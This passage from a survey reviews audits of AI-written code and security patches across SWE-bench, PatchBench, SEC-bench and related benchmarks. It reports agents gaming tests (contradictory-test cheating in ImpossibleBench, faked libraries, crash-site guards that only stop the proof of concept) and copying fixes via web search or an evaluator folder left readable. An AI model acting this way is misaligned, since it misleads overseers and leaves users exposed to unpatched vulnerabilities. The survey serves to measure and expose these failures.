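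The remaining 6 were false alarms. Some tests used inputs that the program was never meant to receive, and in three cases the developers' fix was imperfect or included an unrelated optimisation. The method caught only 274 of the 381 patches that people had judged overfitting (72 per cent), and coverage was poor for a project whose functions needed elaborate data structures as input.

Held-out tests avoid the reader's bias, but they too can reveal faults only on the inputs they contain. The rates in the table for constraint-based tools are therefore minimums, provided the tests' expected answers are right. The method also needs two thorough, independent test suites, which is why both studies that relied on it used very small programs. For nine bugs in large Java projects, Le, Thung and colleagues went back to comparing patches with the developers' code. They accepted only simple rewordings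 of that code, which left little room for opinion but risked rejecting correct patches.

These percentages describe tools that mostly deleted, copied or adjusted single expressions, so they don't predict how current models will perform. A language model can write new logic that GenProg could not produce, and its wrong patches are less likely to be crude deletions. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (2025) revisits Smith's question for language models working on whole software projects.

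## Audits of language-model agents on ordinary software bugs

Most evidence on how often language-model agents write correct patches comes from SWE-bench, the benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn, and from researchers who rechecked its results. SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request on the code-hosting site GitHub) with the change the project's developers made to resolve it. The agent does not see the tests used to judge its patch.

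Some of those tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix, so they check whether the agent solved the reported problem. Others pass both before and after the fix, and check whether the agent broke anything. A patch that passes all of them counts as "resolved", so a resolved patch is plausible but not necessarily correct.

Some of the original tasks were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests required details that the issue didn't mention. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the top score on this subset had reached 80.9 per cent by February 2026, and explains why the company stopped using the subset.

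A high score can mislead in several ways, which pose different risks to someone who installs patches without reading them. Weak tests let wrong patches through. An agent that finds or remembers the developers' fix probably submits a correct patch, but it may do much worse on a bug that nobody has fixed. An agent that games the tests can pass them without solving the problem.

### Wrong patches that passed

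*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 test-passing patches that SWE-agent, then a leading system, had written with GPT-4. Three researchers independently compared each patch with the developers' fix. They judged 78 (31 per cent) to be wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, and blamed weak tests for letting them pass. For another 82 (33 per cent), the issue or the comments under it already contained the solution. They accepted the other 91 as correct.

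The paper gives two corrected scores for the agent, 3.97 and 5.49 per cent, down from 12.47. The original score corresponds to 286 resolved tasks, but only 251 had a full pass confirmed in the test logs. The lower score counts the 91 accepted patches. The higher one corresponds to 126 patches, which is 286 minus the 160 suspicious ones, so it seems to include the 35 unconfirmed patches that the researchers had set aside.

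Comparing patches by eye is also error-prone. Aleithan and colleagues give an example in which the task was to make a set in the web framework Django reversible. They call the agent's patch wrong because it reversed only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the developers' patch reversed the whole dictionary. But in Python, reversing a dictionary yields its keys in reverse order, so the two patches, as described, give the same result.

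Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, relied more on running the code. They took 877 passing patches from three agents that had scored between 53.0 and 62.2 per cent on Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8 per cent) failed. Developers could catch these errors before installing a patch by running the tests they already have.

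They then used differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for different results. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model the agent's patch and the developers' fix and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6 per cent), including 215 that had passed all the developers' tests.

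The researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51, mostly because the issue did not specify what the program should do. From this they estimated that 11 per cent of all passing patches were wrong and that these errors inflated the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points. The estimate counts only definite errors. If all 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31 per cent.

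Of the 22 incorrect patches, 14 broke or changed behaviour unrelated to the issue, and 6 were partial fixes. In one case, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user turned off automatic evaluation. The developers corrected the check, but the agent disabled it whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted coordinates that really were imaginary. In a security patch, a mistake like this could remove a protection, as the early repair tools did in libtiff.

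Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also found wrong patches by adding tests. In *UTBoost*, they had GPT-4o write extra tests and checked by hand the patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix. One task required the plotting library seaborn to fit a curve to data with gaps. The original test covered only points with both coordinates missing, and an agent's patch passed it but raised an error when just one was missing. The researchers found inadequate tests for 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. Of the 584 passing patches for those tasks, 92 (15.7 per cent) were wrong.

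They also found errors in the program that read the test logs. For example, it could miss a test whose name ran over two lines. Correcting these errors exposed 79 more patches in Verified that had wrongly passed, so part of the inflation came from the harness, as it had with GenProg.

A larger project, SWE-ABS, deliberately created faulty patches and kept the tests that caught them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that these tests lowered the top Verified score from 78.80 to 62.20 per cent. Wu and colleagues report that they rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about a fifth.

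### Fixes that agents copied or remembered

SWE-bench uses public projects, so a model may have seen the answers in training. To test this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task in SWE-bench Verified over 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced the developers' fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue did not ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1.

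OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks are larger and cover several programming languages. But agents could look up the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the developers' fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

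Copying makes the score a poor predictor of performance on new vulnerabilities, which have no fix to copy. It does not mean that more of the accepted patches are wrong, because a copied fix is usually as good as the original. Models may likewise have memorised published security patches.

### Agents that game the tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) directly measured how often agents game tests. It changed the tests of existing programming tasks to conflict with the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by going against the instructions. GPT-5, the strongest model tried, did this on 54.0 per cent of one set of altered SWE-bench tasks, despite prompts worded to discourage cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

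The 54 per cent figure is not the rate at which agents cheat in ordinary repair, where an honest solution usually exists. But an agent that cannot find the real fix for a vulnerability is in a similar position to one whose task has no honest solution, and it may instead write a patch that handles only the proof of concept.

Later models also passed tests in ways that would not work outside the benchmark. When Dan and colleagues cut off internet access in 2026, some agents that could not download a software library made a fake version of it outside their patch. The patch passed in the agent's workspace but failed on a clean copy of the project, so testing on a clean copy catches the problem. The researchers saw this in only a handful of tasks, and the agents may just have been trying to get the code to build.

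### Correct patches that the tests reject

Tests can also make a score too low. OpenAI examined 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required a particular implementation. One imported a function named "get_annotation", a name the issue never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features the issue had not requested.

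The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that the model often failed, where flaws are likely to be concentrated. It amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16 per cent of the full 500 are flawed. That is broadly in line with a separate audit cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, which found that the issue and the developers' change did not match in 13.6 per cent of Verified tasks.

SWE-Bench Pro had similar problems. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, OpenAI's human reviewers most often chose weak tests as the main problem, so most of the flaws they found were of other kinds. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable.

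Dan and colleagues then had 23 engineers help overhaul the benchmark. The team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In 141 of these, the main defect was a test that required something the instructions did not state, and in 34 it was a test that checked too little. In one task, the hidden test required an application to appear as "Sample", while agents following the instructions reported "Sample.app". No earlier run had solved it. Once the instructions mentioned removing the ending, all five systems the team compared did so.

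On the 642 tasks in the revised version, published in October 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4 per cent, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9. These scores show that flaws in the benchmark caused many earlier failures. But the scores are still pass rates, and a wrong patch could pass if nobody had noticed a gap in the tests. The engineers discarded tasks whose tests they recognised as too weak, but they wrote almost no new tests.

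A fair audit has to look for tests that reject reasonable fixes as well as tests that accept wrong ones. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit from November 2026 in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol checked 2,265 tasks from the SWE-Gym training collection. A suspected error counted only if the tests rejected an actual alternative fix or a specific input showed that an actual patch was wrong. The models still had to judge whether an alternative fix was reasonable.

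### What maintainers would accept

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the judgments of maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and they did not know which patches came from AI.

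The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human fixes, all of which their projects had already merged. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 68 per cent. After that adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Without the adjustment, METR's averages imply that the maintainers accepted about 37 per cent of the passing AI patches.

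Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the issue or broke other code, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so it does not follow that half of the patches malfunctioned. Style matters to people who will maintain the code for years, but much less to someone who urgently needs to close a security hole. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

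METR found little sign that the tests were too strict. Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. But with so few issues, the true share of issues with valid patches that fail the tests could be as high as 19 per cent, so the result does not contradict OpenAI's.

### Why the error rates cannot be averaged

These audits give error rates from 8 to about 50 per cent. It is tempting to average them, but they measure different things. Wu and colleagues, who reviewed 33 primary studies of patch correctness in November 2026, deliberately calculated no overall rate. Instead, they recorded five kinds of information about each study:

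- **Test provenance and exposure:** where the tests came from, and whether the repair system saw them or their results.
- **Behavioural scope:** which inputs and functions the tests covered.
- **Oracle basis and dependence:** what decided the right answer, and whether it shared a source with the patch.
- **Execution integrity:** whether the intended tests ran and the harness read their results correctly.
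- **Label adjudication:** how people decided that a patch was wrong, and what they did with unclear cases.

The table shows how much the main results differ in the patches they cover and in what counts against a patch.

| Audit | Patches in the denominator | Share counted against | What counted against a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues, 2024 | 251 passing patches from one agent | 31% | Readers judged it wrong, incomplete or misplaced |
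| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 877 passing patches from three agents | 7.8% | It failed the project's other tests |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | The same 877 | 29.6% | It behaved differently from the developers' fix |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 77 of the patches that behaved differently | 29% | Readers judged it definitely wrong |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | 584 passing patches for 26 poorly tested tasks | 15.7% | It failed an added test |
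| SWE-ABS, 2026 | 11,041 passing patches | 20% | It failed a strengthened test |
| METR, 2026 | Passing patches from five models | about 50%, adjusted | A maintainer would not merge it |
| Ma and colleagues, 2026 | 425 passing patches from Claude Opus 4.8 | 32% | It failed a new test that the developers' fix passed |

Wang and colleagues' 29 per cent is a share of a sample drawn from the patches in their 29.6 per cent, so the two figures do not confirm each other. The 7.8 and 29.6 per cent cannot be added together, because Wu and colleagues calculate that 45 patches fall into both groups. The 15.7 per cent covers only tasks already known to have poor tests, so it is weak evidence about Verified as a whole.

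Ma and colleagues write that their audit overturned 26.8 per cent of the patches that had passed every test. The correct figure is 31.5 per cent, because the audit overturned 134 of 425 passing patches. They got 26.8 by subtracting 58.2 from 85.0, which are both percentages of all 500 tasks.

Ma and colleagues' result is the most recent in the table and comes from the strongest model. Some of the differences from the developers' fixes may be acceptable, but there is no sign in this result that the gap between passing the tests and matching those fixes had closed by September 2026, even though scores had risen by more than 20 points since Wang and colleagues' study.

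## Controlled benchmarks of AI-written security patches

SWE-bench covers mostly ordinary bugs and feature requests, so audits of it don't show how often an agent's security patches are correct. Benchmarks for security repair usually grade a patch by rerunning the proof of concept (PoC). *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, built with little human work. Language-model agents rebuilt old versions of C and C++ programs, used a PoC to reproduce each publicly reported vulnerability, and isolated a fix. This produced 200 working tasks from 898 candidates, at $0.87 per task. A repair agent's patch passes if the program compiles and its memory checker no longer reports an error on the PoC.

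The best agent in 2025 passed 34.0 per cent of the tasks. A year later, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3 per cent of 300 tasks on a larger version of the benchmark (Shen, Li and colleagues, *PATCHBENCH*, 2026). The benchmark's successor, *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), tests whether agents can reproduce vulnerabilities, not whether they can patch them.

Shen and colleagues found reasons to doubt that Codex was repairing nearly everything. Codex changed a function on the crash trace in 81 per cent of its patches. In 92 tasks the developers had fixed the bug outside the functions on the trace, yet 64 per cent of Codex's patches for these tasks changed a function on the trace and stopped the PoC.

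### A guard at the crash site

One of these tasks involves mruby, a small implementation of the programming language Ruby. Its compiler translates a program into simple instructions, and its virtual machine runs them. Both must follow the same convention for passing arguments to a function. The compiler puts up to 14 arguments in separate slots but packs 15 or more into an array, so the virtual machine looks for an array when it counts 15.

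The vulnerability, CVE-2022-1276, came from a miscount in the compiler. Certain assignments use two extra slots, one for a keyword argument and one for the assigned value, so 13 ordinary arguments bring the total to 15. The compiler should have started packing the ordinary arguments into an array at 13, but its check used 14. With exactly 13, it left them in separate slots, and the virtual machine treated the first argument as an array and read memory it should not have accessed.

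The developers corrected the check in the compiler. The agent instead made the virtual machine check, just before the point of the crash, that the first argument was an array.

| Assignment with 13 ordinary arguments | Unpatched | Agent's patch | Developers' patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| To part of a string, first argument not an array | invalid memory read | no crash, but arguments still not packed | fixed |
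| To part of a string, first argument an array | wrong arguments used, no crash | wrong arguments used, no crash | fixed |
| To part of an array | invalid memory read | invalid memory read | fixed |

The PoC tests only the first row. An attacker could still cause the invalid read by assigning to part of an array instead of a string. No crash-based test would catch the problem in the second row, because the program keeps running with the wrong data.

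### How PatchBench chose and altered its tasks

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to make this shortcut fail. They started from ARVO, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities in open-source C and C++ programs, and kept only the vulnerabilities that developers had fixed outside the crash trace. For each one, they also compared the functions active when the PoC first reached the faulty code with those active at the crash. They dropped the vulnerability if more than half of all these functions were active at both points.

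Next they tried to prevent agents from reusing fixes seen in training. For each vulnerability, they reversed the developers' fix to get a change that reintroduces the flaw, then searched the project's history for the newest version in which that change still worked. They applied the change to that version and rewrote the surrounding code by renaming variables, restructuring loops, swapping operands and moving conditions into new functions. The developers' original patch no longer fitted the resulting code.

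Finally, they wrote a reference patch for each task by hand, because the recorded fixes did not always repair the bug. One commit in the graphics library Skia, listed as the fix for a buffer overflow, had only changed how the fuzzer built its test inputs, so the PoC stopped working but the overflow remained. They removed unrelated edits from other fixes and discarded tasks like this one, which left 213 tasks from 32 projects.

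### Validation step by step

PatchBench judges each patch on inputs that the agent never sees.

1. **Generate inputs.** One fuzzer starts from the PoC, follows its path through the program and branches off at various points. A second explores the program more broadly. Each runs for ten minutes. The first finds a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability and the second finds 4.
2. **Sort them.** The evaluators run every input on the vulnerable program and on a copy with the reference patch. Inputs that trigger the reported crash only in the vulnerable program become the crashing set. Inputs that cause no memory error in either become the benign set.
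3. **Check security.** The agent's patch fails if any input in the crashing set still causes a memory error.
4. **Check behaviour.** On the benign set, the agent's version must cause no memory errors and must produce the same output as the reference version. The evaluators first run the reference version three times and discard inputs whose output varies.
5. **Run the unit tests.** The agent's version must pass every project test that the reference version passes.

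The comparison uses the reference version because a correct fix may change what the program does on harmless inputs. In the mruby case, the unpatched program gave wrong answers without crashing, so a comparison with it would have favored patches that kept those answers.

### What the stricter checks found

Shen and colleagues ran 11 agents with web search turned off, most with a budget of $5 per task. The first three columns below give percentages of all 213 tasks. The last column, calculated from them, is the share of PoC-stopping patches that passed every check.

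| Agent and model | Stops the PoC | Passes security checks | Passes everything | Correct share of PoC-stopping patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% | 61% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% | 59% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% | 58% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% | 57% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 44% |
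| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% | 64% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% | 55% |

On average, grading by the PoC alone made the agents look 1.83 times as successful as they were. It also ranked some agents in the wrong order. For example, OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped far more PoCs than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

Codex produced 207 patches that stopped the PoC. Of these, 33 failed on another crashing input, so the vulnerability was still open. Another 48 passed the security checks but failed the behaviour checks or unit tests, and 126 passed everything.

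RoboDuck, a system built for the AIxCC repair competition, solved the fewest tasks but had the highest share of correct patches among those that stopped the PoC (63 of 99). Its lead over Codex is too small to mean much. But RoboDuck lets the model end a run without a patch when its confidence is low, and if a system produces no patch for hard cases, the patches it does produce can be safer to install than its solve rate suggests.

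A larger budget made little difference. Codex's solve rate rose from 59.2 per cent at $5 per task to 61.5 per cent at $15, then stayed there up to $25. There were 67 tasks that none of the 11 agents solved.

About half of Codex's 81 failures were local guards like the one in mruby. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one list just before the code would have written past its end, but other inputs carried the same bad values into different lists. In a second group of failures, the patch stopped the overflow but damaged the output. For example, after Claude Code rewrote a loop in Assimp, which imports 3D models, the program returned a different number of faces for the same model.

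Some patches deleted the vulnerable feature, as GenProg's patches often had. The agent Buttercup fixed an overflow in nDPI, a network-traffic analyser, by removing the block that extracted information about encrypted connections. A few patches were too broad and rejected valid inputs along with the malicious ones.

PatchBench also accepts some incomplete patches. Shen and colleagues reviewed patches that had passed every check and found that 7.1 per cent of Codex's, about 9 of the 126, left part of the root cause in place. Excluding these lowers the correct share of Codex's PoC-stopping patches from 61 to about 57 per cent. Twenty minutes of fuzzing cannot reach every path, and a more thorough search may find more flaws. *P2Patch* (2026), which treats each accepted patch as a new target, got past accepted patches in 41 per cent of runs.

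### Did the agents remember the fixes?

Like SWE-bench, SEC-bench uses public bugs whose fixes a model may remember. Shen and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1, DiffBLEU, to measure how closely patches resembled the developers' own. DiffBLEU gives 60 per cent of the weight to the changed lines, ignoring comments and treating additions and deletions separately, and 40 per cent to the control flow and data flow around them. They counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75. On 100 patches that three researchers had labelled by hand, this threshold produced no false alarms, and only 1.1 per cent of the patches below it were close matches.

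| Model | Memorised, model alone | Memorised, model as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |

About 25 per cent of the agents' patches were close to the developers' own, compared with 11 per cent of those written by the models alone. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context an agent gathers helps the model recall the fix.

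But the score only measures how closely a patch resembles the developers' fix, and an agent can write a similar patch without having memorized theirs. Many memory bugs have an obvious short fix, such as adding a missing bounds check, which two programmers might independently write the same way. An agent can also test its patch, so its patches may be closer to the developers' simply because they are better. According to Le and colleagues, SEC-bench also leaves each project's full change history in the agent's workspace, so an agent could have looked up the fix.

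On PatchBench, the share above the threshold fell to between 0 and 1.4 per cent, which shows that agents were not reproducing old patches there. The drop is weaker evidence that memory caused the high SEC-bench scores, because about 40 per cent of the PatchBench patches changed entirely different places from the reference patch and so scored zero.

Garg and Degiovanni (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, tested 14 models on 15 real Java vulnerabilities and 41 artificial variants of them. The models patched the real ones more often, which could mean they had memorized the fixes. But 28 of the 41 variants came from four of the vulnerabilities, so a few hard cases could have produced much of the difference.

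### Grading with the developers' own tests

For a stricter check on the 112 bugs in their C, C++, Go and Rust collection, Le and colleagues ran the tests that developers had added with each fix instead of generating inputs. They compared three generations of Anthropic's Claude models in the same open-source harness, OpenCode. The prompt explained how to build and test the project but did not include the PoC.

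| Model | Stops the PoC | Passes regression tests | Passes the developer's test | PoC-stopping patches that fail the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33% |

With the best of the three models, a third of the patches that stopped the PoC still failed the developer's test. Nearly every patch passed the projects' existing tests, so those tests caught few of these failures.

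In Le and colleagues' results, the pass rate on the PoC rose by 12.5 percentage points between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, and the pass rate on the developer's test rose by 16.9. The gap between the two remains large, but it narrowed, almost entirely with the newest model. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that models are getting better at suppressing symptoms much faster than at satisfying developers.

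*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a related benchmark of three repair systems on 209 vulnerabilities from 20 projects. More than 40 per cent of the patches that had passed the PoC and existing tests failed the tests the developers added. The researchers compared the patches that also passed those tests with the developers' fixes by hand, and found that over 70 per cent were equivalent in meaning. Shi and Xing worked on both this paper and the 112-bug study, so the two results are not fully independent.

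### How prompts and leaked answers move the score

Le and colleagues also used a single model, Sonnet 4.0, and varied the information they gave it. The table converts their percentages into numbers of bugs.

| Information added | Bugs | PoC stopped, before → after | Developer's test passed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and test instructions, C/C++ | 25 | 18 → 23 | 7 → 9 |
| Build and test instructions, Go | 62 | 45 → 43 | 25 → 26 |
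| Build and test instructions, Rust | 25 | 20 → 21 | 14 → 14 |
| PoC as readable code, Go | 62 | 43 → 59 | 26 → 30 |
| PoC as a binary or text file, C/C++ | 25 | 23 → 23 | 9 → 9 |

Build instructions helped mainly in C and C++, where each project compiles differently. Go and Rust projects mostly use the same standard commands, which the model could work out on its own. Readable PoCs had the largest effect because they reveal more about a bug than binary files do. The C and C++ bugs also already came with a crash trace.

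With the readable PoC, a net 16 more patches for the Go bugs stopped the crash, but only 4 more passed the developer's test. The share of PoC-stopping patches that also passed the developer's test fell from 60 to 51 per cent. Each condition ran only once, so small differences may be chance. Still, this pattern is what one would expect when an agent can see the check it has to pass. A real repair system would normally have the PoC too.

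Leaked answers can raise a score much further. Le and colleagues describe runs of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 in which the agent obtained the developers' fix in three ways:

- **Web search.** For a bug in xz, a compression package for Go, the agent's first four actions after reading the report were web requests, and the last of them fetched the developers' patch.
- **Project history.** The report for a bug in bluemonday, which cleans unsafe HTML, said that an earlier bug had come back. The agent searched the project's history for the earlier fix and reused its change almost line for line.
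- **Loose file permissions.** For a crash in PHP's debugger, the agent had access to the evaluator's own folder. It read the developers' patch there and submitted identical edits.

A human programmer would sensibly check the history of a recurring bug, so the second case isn't cheating in any ordinary sense. But, as with SWE-Bench Pro, a score that depends on copied fixes is weak evidence of how well a model can patch new vulnerabilities.

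Faults in the test setup can also make agents look worse than they are. In the web framework Fiber, an agent wrote a correct fix and, as instructed, added tests for it. The developers' test changed the same lines, so the evaluator could not apply it and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32 per cent of cases in one full run. The researchers fixed this by restoring the original test files before applying the developers' tests. In another setup, Claude Code called a second model to check each command for safety. The harness had no connection to that model, so every command waited about two minutes, and agents working on large projects could run out of time.

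### Patches written in one attempt

Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, tested a much weaker arrangement. A model received the vulnerable Java code and the type of weakness, and had to return the corrected code without running anything. The paper calls the model Gemini 2.0 Flash in its introduction and Gemini 3.0 Flash when describing the experiment, but both are among Google's smaller, faster models. The model wrote 319 patches for 64 vulnerabilities.

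Of the patches, 24.8 per cent were fully correct, meaning that they compiled, blocked the exploit and passed the project's tests. A further 10.3 per cent passed the tests but left the program exploitable. Just over half neither blocked the exploit nor passed the tests, and 13.2 per cent did not compile. Current agents, which can read the whole project and test their work, produce fully correct patches far more often.

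The 10.3 per cent figure understates the danger for a project that has no exploit to test with. Such a project would accept every patch that passed its ordinary tests. Of the 319 patches, 112 did so, and 33 of those (29 per cent) left the vulnerability open. A slightly smaller test suite would have let through more patches. The median patch passed 99.9 per cent of the tests that the human fix passed, so dozens of the patches counted as breaking the program must have failed only about one test in a thousand.

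Results also varied widely by type of weakness. The model fixed 45 per cent of infinite loops but none of the 40 input-validation cases, where the right answer depends on what the application should accept. For permission errors, 35 per cent of patches passed the project's tests but were still insecure. C and C++ benchmarks that rely on memory errors don't cover permission errors, because showing a file to the wrong person doesn't crash the program.

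### Which checks may reject good patches

A stricter check is an improvement only if the additional patches it rejects are bad. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes three checks that good patches pass but bad patches may also pass: replaying the proof-of-concept exploit, running existing tests, and fuzzing. Checks based on the developers' solution can catch more bad patches, but they can also reject good ones.

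| Check added to the PoC | Rejected, of PoC-stopping patches | How it could reject a good patch |
|---|---|---|
| More crashing inputs (Codex on PatchBench) | 33 of 207 (16%) | Rarely, for example if the reference patch also fixed a second bug |
| Crashing inputs, output comparison and unit tests (Codex on PatchBench) | 81 of 207 (39%) | Two valid fixes may treat an odd input differently |
| Developer's test (Claude Opus 4.7, 112 bugs) | 33 of 101 (33%) | The test may require one particular interface or error message |

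The output comparison seems the most likely to fail a correct patch, because fuzzers produce many malformed files and a careful patch might reject some that the reference patch accepts. Shen and colleagues read all 18 Codex patches that had failed only this comparison and judged that none had fixed the vulnerability. In the case of the PHP range() bug, a developer's test also caught a patch that was wrong. Neither case gives an error rate for the check as a whole.

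PatchEval, a benchmark from ByteDance, could reject good patches because some of its tests came from the projects' own regression tests and accepted only one style of fix. In July 2026, Wei, Zeng and colleagues released a revised version in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities*, with 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python. The new tests check whether the vulnerability remains exploitable, and are so strict that the original developers' fix may fail some of them.

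### Task selection and newer models

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.3 per cent on SEC-bench, 83.9 per cent on the revised PatchEval and 59.2 per cent on PatchBench. The benchmarks use different tasks as well as different checks. PatchBench deliberately excludes vulnerabilities that an agent could properly fix at the crash site, and these are common. In SEC-bench, the developers' fix lay outside the crash trace in only 92 of 300 tasks.

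If an agent correctly repaired 59 per cent of vulnerabilities of that kind and 90 per cent of the rest, it would correctly repair about 80 per cent of SEC-bench's tasks. The 90 per cent is a guess, but the example shows why PatchBench's rate should not be applied to all memory bugs. PatchBench's altered code may also be harder to read than the original. But its agents always had a working PoC and a ready-made build, which a real vulnerability report may lack.

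*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, November 2026) tested the newest models on 250 tasks, made by planting vulnerabilities in real open-source projects. The tasks cover eight languages and 185 types of weakness, including access control and authentication. The agents received a description of the system and the threats it faces, but no PoC and no hint of what was wrong or where. A patch passed if it blocked the evaluators' exploits and kept the existing functions working. Reviewers added tests where incomplete repairs had passed and rewrote tests that had accepted only one particular fix.

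Each agent made four separate attempts at every task. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average success rate, 67.1 per cent, and solved 75.0 per cent of the C and C++ tasks. GPT-6 Astra came fourth with 64.2 per cent, just behind Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon. Attempts also counted as failures if the agent never found the vulnerability or the model provider's safety filter blocked the request. The rates therefore can't be compared with PatchBench's to measure progress, and they don't give the share of accepted patches that are correct.

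Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also compared Opus 5.5's four attempts at each task. It succeeded all four times on 132 tasks and failed all four times on 52. On the other 66, it fixed the vulnerability in some attempts but not others, even though the agent and instructions were the same. The evaluators could tell which attempts had worked because they had planted the vulnerabilities and written exploits for them.

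## The 1Password study of six complex vulnerabilities and its critics

In August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password reported that only 26 per cent of AI-written patches for six recent vulnerabilities were fully correct, less than half the rate of the best agents on PatchBench. The security consultancy Trail of Bits reanalysed part of the same data and put the figure at 86 per cent. The two figures differ so much because a correctness rate depends on the bugs, the instructions and the graders.

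### How the study worked

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, chose six serious open-source vulnerabilities made public between 26 March and 12 May 2026. They affected the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, and Spring AI, a Java framework for building AI applications. The bugs were so new that the models had probably not seen the fixes in training. Each official fix also had to involve several files, functions or code paths, which ruled out simple bugs. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the team wanted bugs serious enough that defenders would turn to a language model for a quick fix.

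Two agents wrote the patches, Codex with ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. They worked in three modes: writing a patch in one go, revising it with the help of an automatic validator, and exploring freely. Each bug had nine prompts, which varied in how much information they gave the agent and whether that information was correct. Twenty attempts at every combination produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the agent had looked for the official fix, leaving 6,080.

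The two models that wrote the patches also graded them against the official fixes. Each patch received one grade from a fresh session of the model that wrote it and one from the other model, and the researchers averaged the two. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results.

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
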